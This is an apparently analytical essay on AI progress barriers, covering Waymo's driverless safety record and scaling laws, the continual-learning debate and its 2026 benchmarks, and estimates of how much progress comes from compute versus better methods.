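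| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting it takes much less driving if a fleet is far safer than human drivers than if it is only slightly safer. By this calculation, no test fleet could drive far enough for developers to finish testing before launch, so Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other methods, and thought that limited public services might be an essential step before widespread use. Waymo expanded roughly in this way, one area at a time.

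### Sensors, maps and simulation

Developers made the problem easier by giving cars information that a human driver lacks. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, detects the shape of a car's surroundings even in the dark. Detailed three-dimensional maps record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in advance, so the software mainly has to track whatever moves or has changed. When Ford made its 2016 forecast, it had used lidar for both mapping and driving for more than ten years and was investing in lidar and mapping companies. Improvements in these tools helped the whole field, but relying on maps meant that a company had to map each new area before serving it.

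Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event thousands of times and vary its details. Waymo used it to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when Waymo's software replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when the software replaced the other driver. Simulation cannot establish how safe a car is, because engineers can reconstruct only the events they know about, and the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

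### Scaling laws for driving

Learned models gradually took over work once done with handwritten rules, and researchers at Waymo have tested whether these models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a transformer that receives the last five seconds of movement by nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. Like a language model, it produces a sequence of tokens, but each token stands for a small movement. Other software had already identified the objects, so the experiments cover prediction and planning but not vision.

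The team trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Loss fell as a power law of compute, as it does for text. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used 2.8 times as many training examples. The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect driving needs more data relative to model size than language does because models must see many examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

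The curve also flattened slightly at the largest budgets. This may mean the models were approaching the irreducible loss, since nobody can fully predict what a pedestrian will do. But the flattening could also come from the limited dataset, repeated use of the same examples, or details lost between the vision software and the model.

Better prediction does not guarantee better driving, because a small mistake can put a car in a position its training data never covered. The team therefore had each model drive a simulated car for 30 seconds per run, choosing a new action every tenth of a second while other road users moved around it. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell roughly as a power law of training compute. Earlier studies often found that better prediction did not improve driving, but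 most compared models of different designs, whereas this study changed only the scale.

More computation while driving also helped. A small model could match a larger one by generating more possible futures, which the team then grouped into a few predictions. Beyond a certain point, using the larger model was a better use of computation.

These results support the view that scale improves driving, but they don't show that scale alone could make it safe. The failure count includes overcautious runs as well as collisions. Failures can also fall slowly under a power law. If they fell as compute to the power −0.2, for example, cutting them tenfold would take 100,000 times the compute. Average drivers would have about four reported injuries and probably no deaths over the 5.6 million miles in the training data, so the data offer very few examples of serious crashes to learn from. Timing also counts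 against scale as the main explanation, because Waymo had been running its public service for almost five years when these results appeared.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo's service grew quickly once the cars were reliable enough. It went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month. Its cars had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March and 271 million by the end of June, which is about 4 million miles a week over that period.

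Waymo's service is still limited. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion of the permitted zones in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. New cities do not get every kind of trip at once. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it did not yet offer freeway or airport rides there, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A car in an unusual situation can also send a request for more information to a person at a remote centre. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

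### Safety compared with human drivers

The best current comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers the 271 million miles its cars drove to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
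|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check much of it because federal rules require the company to report its crashes and it publishes the data behind its results. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), applied much the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

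How safe Waymo's cars appear depends heavily on the human benchmark. Drivers in the San Francisco area have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

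Driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied. Empty cars might make the injury results look better because they have no occupants to injure, but the comparison counts injuries to anyone in a crash.

The main gaps in the figures are freeways and cities with much snow, though Waymo has since opened in Denver. Waymo has also driven too little to compare deaths separately. People have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, so the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest case are not enough. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they serve is strong. A lower death rate is likely, given the fall in serious injuries, but has not yet been demonstrated.

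### The teenager who learns in 20 hours

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long used driving to argue that current AI lacks something basic. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while machines need vastly more experience. Waymo's scaling experiments, for example, used more than 22,000 times as many hours of human driving data. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a model of how the world works, and so knows before the first lesson that a car taking a bend too fast will leave the road.

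The comparison leaves out the 16 or more years in which the teenager learned to see, move and predict what other people will do. A person with 20 hours of practice is also not yet a safe driver, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. But LeCun's point about efficiency still holds, because no existing system could watch ordinary life for 16 years and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

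A driverless service can be safe without a machine that learns as people do. Each teenager must learn separately, but a company can train one system and copy it into thousands of cars. It can also use lidar, maps and remote staff, and refuse trips that the car cannot handle. Waymo's injury record shows that this approach is safe enough on the streets it serves. LeCun's argument better explains why the technology is expensive and has spread slowly. If a car could reason about unfamiliar hazards as well as an adult can, it would need less data and less preparation for each new city.

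### One missing idea or many improvements?

Driverless cars appear to have advanced mainly through many improvements. The cars of 2005 already combined laser sensors with software that planned a path, and Waymo's cars still do. Since then, developers have added better sensors and maps, neural networks that recognise objects, transformers that predict movement, and more realistic simulation, and have spent years finding and fixing uncommon failures. Some of these were important new methods, but no single one made the cars able to drive safely.

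Part of the delay was not technical. Companies also had to obtain permits, pay for fleets that lost money, and keep regulators' trust after accidents. More efficient learning might have shortened the delay by reducing the number of examples engineers had to collect of each hazard. Companies would still have needed evidence of safety, since even a perfect driver would have to cover 275 million miles to show, by RAND's standard, that it caused no more deaths than people do.

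## Learning from experience after training

The teenager in LeCun's example keeps getting better at driving for years after passing the test. A language model doesn't get better at a job by doing it, because its developer stops adjusting its parameters before release. As of December 2026, people still disagree about how much this matters. Some think AI systems need a new way of learning before they can do most jobs, while others expect better memory and frequent retraining to be enough.

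### Why a released model stays the same

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after the main training has ended. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, describes it with the equation

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

where θ is the model's parameters (also called weights), *s* is whatever the software around the model keeps, such as notes, *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In a released model θ stays fixed, so anything that carries over from one task to the next has to be in *s*.

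Models do learn within a session. A model can pick up a writer's style from a few corrected paragraphs in its context, the text available to it while answering. This ability came with scale, and GPT-3 was the first well-known example. But the context has a maximum length. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in five days. Long contexts also require a lot of computation, because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

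The agent can instead save notes and reload them later. Notes are easy to keep, but the agent loses whatever they leave out. In a June 2025 essay on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model. The trouble is that many skills share the same parameters. Training on new material moves those parameters in whatever direction helps with the new material, and nothing in the loss protects the old skills. Researchers showed in 1989 that a network can lose much of what it knew in this way, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to add a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to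 the old skills:

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the value of parameter *i* before the new training, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

A third remedy leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The best-known kind, LoRA, changes a table of 8,000 by 8,000 parameters by adding the product of two thin tables, one 8,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 8,000. This requires training 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million, so a developer could train a separate add-on for each customer.

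According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), when there is a lot of new data, developers more commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. This can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### How much data people and models need

Sample efficiency, unlike continual learning, concerns how much data a system needs to learn something, whether or not the learning lasts. A model that grasps a user's preferences from three corrections and loses them when the session ends is sample-efficient but is not learning continually. A system that retrained every night on millions of records would learn continually but need far more data. Discussions of AI at work often treat the two as one problem because good employees need few examples and also remember what they learn.

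Language models are far less sample-efficient than people. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on one trillion to 10 trillion, which is 10,000 to a million times as many. Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. In a June 2026 piece on Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used a figure of 200 million language tokens for a person. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have seen 50,000 times as many.

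These figures count only language, so they leave out what people see and touch, what evolution built into the brain, and the benefit of going over old memories. They also compare learners that end up knowing different things, since language models can answer questions on contract law that small children can't. Frank suggests that children's existing concepts, their other senses and the social nature of the speech they hear may help explain the gap. Patel doubts that sensory data explains much of it.

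Patel considers whether scale could close the gap, since larger models need less data. If one synapse does the work of one parameter, the brain has about 100 trillion parameters, roughly 20 times his estimate for a leading model. But he points out that the scaling formula has separate terms for parameters and data, and a larger model reduces only the parameter term.

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted in 2022 shows how little this helps. Their exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the size of the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term entirely. The data could then shrink until the data term alone equalled the old total:

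fraction of the data still needed = (1 + 0.82)^(−1/0.28) ≈ 0.12

Even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data, while the gap between language models and people is at least 10,000-fold. The formula behind this estimate comes from models far smaller than today's, and better methods or data would change its constants, but it is good evidence that size alone will not make language models learn from as little text as people do.

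Children's learning may also follow a different kind of curve. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age. If κ is 1, an hour of listening adds the same amount to the odds at any age, and the odds double when the age doubles. The estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If κ is 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

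Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ was about 1. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. His models were versions of GPT-2, so his result may not apply to the largest systems. Those systems can learn a new word from its context, but generally only after training on far more words than any child hears.

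### Patel's case

In a 2025 essay, Patel gave language models' inability to learn continually as his main reason for doubting that AI would soon transform the economy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve as he worked with them. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, without anyone designing a training programme for them.

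Patel's analogy was a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel thought that prompts and notes had the same limit, because much of what a worker learns is hard to put into words. He expected notes to work better in programming, where most of the relevant information is already text.

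He estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also saw a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After that, he expected very rapid change, because copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned.

That December, in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that laboratories were spending heavily to train particular skills into models before release. He argued that this would make little sense if a system that learned like a person were close. It might still make sense for a company that has to sell a useful product in the meantime.

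### Sutton, Javed and continual backpropagation

Sutton's objection is more fundamental than Patel's. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that "continual learning" is an odd phrase, because all natural learning is continual. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. Any model of the world is therefore an approximation that the agent must keep updating. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

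The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that no training before release can prepare an agent for everything. But an agent could record what it discovers in a file, so the hypothesis does not establish that the agent has to update its weights. The case for changing the weights depends more on Patel's point that some skills are hard to write down.

Sutton and Javed base part of their confidence on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Dohare, Sutton and others published in 2024. It addresses loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new things the longer it trains. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. Dohare and colleagues found that during long training, many of a network's artificial neurons become inactive or duplicate one another, leaving less capacity for learning anything new.

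Continual backpropagation adjusts the weights by ordinary backpropagation, the standard training method, and then takes some extra steps after each update:

1. It updates a running score of how useful each unit is: *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units take little notice of it.
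2. It sets aside units that it has replaced recently, so that they have time to become useful.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. When the count passes one, it picks the unit with the lowest score in that layer.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros mean that the replacement has no immediate effect on the network's answers.

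In one experiment the fraction was one in 100,000. A layer of 512 units therefore replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

| Test | Standard training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of tasks, each telling two kinds of image apart | Up to 88% correct at first; by task 2,000, about as bad as a simple linear network | Kept its ability to learn |
| 100 kinds of image, added five at a time | Ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch | No loss compared with retraining |
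| Simulated ant learning to walk | Collapsed after about 3 million steps | Still improving at 50 million steps |

The ant experiment also used L2 regularisation, an old technique that keeps weights small. Used alone, it prevented much of the loss of learning ability in several tests, though continual backpropagation did better overall.

These experiments are strong evidence that standard training gradually reduces a network's ability to learn and that a simple change can prevent this. They do not support Sutton's further claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the same ideas. In the test with 100 kinds of image, the network kept training on the old images throughout, because the team was studying plasticity, not forgetting. The networks were also tiny by current standards, since repeating such experiments on large language models would have cost too much. In a test on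 handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

### How large the missing step is

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what current systems lack. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the only ability for which GPT-5 received no points.

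The tests for this ability resemble ordinary requests at work, such as naming a person the system met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that someone explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on long contexts a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a weakness, and think it will fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated knowledge. They suggest an add-on like LoRA that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience. Yet many of their test questions can be passed with the right answer alone, so a system that kept good enough notes could pass them without changing its weights. GPT-5's scores of zero also date from 2025.

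Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use the same ten abilities to estimate how hard the remaining work is. They sort advances into routine engineering, standard breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer language model. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough, probably a standard one, and that routine engineering would probably fix everything else, including weak visual reasoning and invented facts. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

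The sorting is a matter of judgement, and they were least sure about continual learning. They draw some support from the heads of the leading laboratories, who were all discussing memory in August 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that developers could train models specifically to learn from their context, or update a model's weights while it works, and that there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". These remarks show that the laboratories were working on the problem, but not that they had solved it.

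### Why existing methods might be enough

Two replies published with Patel's essay on Dwarkesh Podcast explain how AI could overcome the barrier without a wholly new kind of system. Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. On this account, models learn in a similar way but judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, and both weaknesses have been shrinking. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers.

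Greenblatt also doubted that AI systems need to match human sample efficiency to have large effects. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A company can also train a model once, on far more data than any person sees, and then run many copies. He therefore expected AI systems to automate AI research before they could learn a job as efficiently as the best people do.

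The other reply came from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. In the scenario, developers retrain their models every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. He argued that once AI systems can do most programming, they will speed up the search for better methods, so an idea that would otherwise arrive in 2032 will arrive much sooner.

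Frequent retraining would probably work well for knowledge that many customers share, such as how to use a new program. It is harder to apply to one editor's taste, because examples are few and the customer may not want to share them. Weekly retraining also requires protection against forgetting. The argument from automated research avoids these difficulties but depends on researchers being able to measure progress on continual learning quickly. If a proper test takes six months, faster programming will not shorten it much.

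Products have so far relied mostly on written memory. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex save memories and reusable instructions, called skills, under rules set by the developers, with some choice about what to keep. A sponsor's message on the podcast page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes a small example, an xAI agent that uses a file of Patel's preferences to suggest clips to his team. Choosing clips was one of the tasks on which AI had disappointed him in 2025. But the message is advertising, and Patel still reviews the suggestions.

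### Measurements from 2026

A high score on a difficult job does not show that a system learned anything while doing it, because the system may have been able to do the job from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, solved this problem by running each system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its past experience available and once starting fresh each time. Their main measure is

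gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The six sequences cover areas such as programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher for using fewer searches. An agent that remembers what the columns mean should need fewer searches as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

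| Memory system | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Whole history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Whole history kept in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
| Notes that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
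| Notes that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

Every system in the table learned something, but none captured much more than a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Results also varied widely between subjects. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting, while the best system overall improved very little at poker.

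Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than special memory systems, although Mem0 matched it on gain when both used GPT-5.4. Most of the sequences have at most a few dozen tasks, which favours keeping the whole history, because a history of several months would not fit in the context window. The larger Opus model gained no more than Sonnet, so these results are no evidence that a stronger model automatically learns more from experience. The team tested no method that changes the weights, and the models date from early 2026.

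*Continual Learning Exam* came out in October and tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 120 jobs. Each job has five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an agent reviews the faults in a computer chip's design, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the repairs, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes throughout. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

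These scores are less informative about learning than they look. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, so an agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each item would pass only about 58% of assignments. Assignments that an agent never reached also count as failures. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Of the agents' attempts that reached each later stage, between 66% and 85% passed, with no steady decline. The paper also includes no run in which the agents lost their notes between jobs, which it acknowledges would be needed to measure the value of those notes.

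The software around the model also mattered. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with one open harness, Hermes-Agent, and 17% with another, OpenClaw. As with the ARC games, some of the apparent barrier may come from poor memory tools. Neither benchmark covered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so both sets of results may understate what the best systems could do by December.

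### What would show that the barrier has fallen

The answer depends on which barrier people mean. One claim is that no system with fixed weights can learn a job as a person does. A system that did so by keeping good enough notes could refute this. The broader claim is that no AI system can learn a job this way, and either that system or one retrained every night could refute it. Employers would care mainly about the broader claim.

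Patel's forecast suggests a test. He asked whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A company could start an AI system and a new hire in the same job on the same day and give them the same feedback. Six months later, both would do a set of new assignments, as would a fresh copy of the AI system without that experience, and judges would compare the results without knowing who produced them. The barrier would be overcome if the experienced system did about as well as the person and clearly better than the fresh copy, in many different jobs, without engineers building special training for each one. The experienced system should also repeat some tasks from before the trial, to check that it had not forgotten how to do them.

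Shorter tests can give earlier evidence. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that keep their skills with agents that start afresh, over sequences of 100 tasks in five fields. It would be a good sign if the gain from keeping skills were still rising towards the end, while a gain that levelled off after a few tasks would support the sceptics. Patel has proposed measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra already does this well on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are short enough for it to keep what it learns in context, so its results provide little evidence about learning over months.

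By that standard, nobody has yet shown that the barrier has been overcome. Although Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in September that if superintelligence has not arrived by 2036, his default explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning. He thought that outcome unlikely.

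The barrier could also become less important even if it remains. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may start out better at a job than the old one would have become through experience. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in the same discussion that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but users begin to find it dumb after a month or so. For work that changes little between employers, a better starting point may be enough. It would not help with knowledge that exists only inside one workplace, because no model can have learned it before being used there.

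## What removed the barriers and how long they lasted

The table lists the machine cases by the date when people first called each task out of reach or first recorded machines failing at it.

| Task | Barrier dates from | Forecast | Passed | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1965 | by 1967 (Simon); perhaps 1992 (Hsu's team) | 1997 | much faster search | little in chess itself |
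| Beating the best Go players | 1997 | a century or more (Hut); ten years (Coulom, 2014) | 2016 | search guided by neural networks | misjudged rings of stones |
| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 2004 | public use within five years (Brin, 2012) | 2020, in part of the Phoenix suburbs | sensors, maps, learned models, testing | most places, heavy snow |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | no date | December 2024 | long reasoning | harder versions |
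| Long addition by language models | 2020, though nobody called it a barrier | none | by 2022 | larger models, written working | small errors that add up |
| Telling word meanings apart | 2020 | might need a new design (OpenAI) | 2022 | about eight times the compute | other tasks still at chance |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2021 | 52% in 2025 | 50% in 2022, 95% in 2024 | mathematical text, written reasoning, rewards | research |
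| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | below 30% for o3 (Chollet) | by June 2026 | better reasoning models | games without instructions |
| A Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | none within ten years (Litt) | September 2026 | better reasoning models, thousands of agents | choosing questions, building theories |
| Learning a job through experience | 2025 | even odds by 2032 (Patel) | not yet | notes, longer contexts | skills that are hard to write down |
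| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | no date | September 2026 | a stronger model that keeps its reasoning | inventing new ideas |

Scale was the main reason AI systems overcame the barriers in chess and word meanings. Deep Blue ran an old search method on far faster hardware, and for word meanings, PaLM was larger than GPT-3 but kept its left-to-right design. Long addition is a mixed case, because larger models got better at it, but small models could also do it by writing out the intermediate steps.

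AI systems needed new methods for Go, mathematics and the ARC puzzles, and those methods needed a great deal of compute. Larger versions of the old systems had made little progress, judging by PaLM's 8.8% on MATH and GPT-4.5's 10% on ARC-AGI-1. But one of the new methods, having models write out their working, helped only once models were large.

Driverless cars improved through many changes over 16 years, none of them decisive. Learning a job through experience is still a barrier, and so is KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, despite almost four years of attempts to fix it.

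### How long the barriers lasted

Excluding long addition, the barriers that fell had lasted between six months and 32 years, with a median of about three and a half years. The median rises to five years if the three ARC tests count as a single barrier that lasted five years. A barrier's length also depends on the starting date chosen. The chess barrier lasted eight years longer if it began with Simon's forecast in 1957 instead of Dreyfus's essay in 1965. Learning on the job has been a barrier for a year and a half if it began with Patel's essay, and for 37 years if it began with the discovery of catastrophic forgetting.

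Barriers also seem to be falling faster. The three from before 2005 lasted at least 16 years, while those from 2019 or later that have already fallen lasted little more than five years at most. But part of this difference is guaranteed, because a barrier from 2019 that has already fallen cannot have lasted more than seven years, whereas one from 1965 had time to last for decades. Any recent barrier that will last 20 years is still standing, so it isn't included in this comparison yet.

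The ARC series is better evidence of a real acceleration, because the same group wrote all three tests and meant each to be harder for machines than the last. The first lasted about five years, the second at most 15 months, and the third six months. However, developers had more reason to prepare for the later versions once the first was famous.

### Dividing the credit between compute and method

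Researchers have tried to measure the contribution of better methods across the whole field. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that they usually define software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability. By this measure, a method that halves the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the compute available.

Measuring this over several years requires a scale that doesn't run out, since models soon reach full marks on most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted

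score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the tests overlap, the formula lets researchers compare two models that never took the same one.

The team then related capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the effect of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share their methods and data but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Using that value, they found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

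e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. On this estimate, better methods therefore account for about 54% of the progress and more compute for the rest. Compute budgets would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to produce the compute share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure of 4.1-fold growth for notable models.

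The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give separate savings of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. In capability units, methods added between 0.1 and 0.5 a year, or 20% to 90% of the total. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for this share, which falls within the range but is only weak support for it.

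Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, now work at Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The same month, McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

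Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, says "most" may not include the largest models, and thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods, so some of the progress credited to methods also depended on larger compute budgets.

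Kaplan's data also include cases in which ability rose while loss barely changed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares o3 with GPT-4o, which had about the same loss but scored 127, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

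These comparisons are good evidence that a new kind of training can add abilities without better text prediction. They don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of compute, because reinforcement learning also takes compute, which the loss from the main training run doesn't reflect. The companies also tested their models under different settings, so small differences in the index mean little.

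### Methods that pay off only at scale

Dividing the credit assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. An earlier study had estimated that new methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test the assumption and find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

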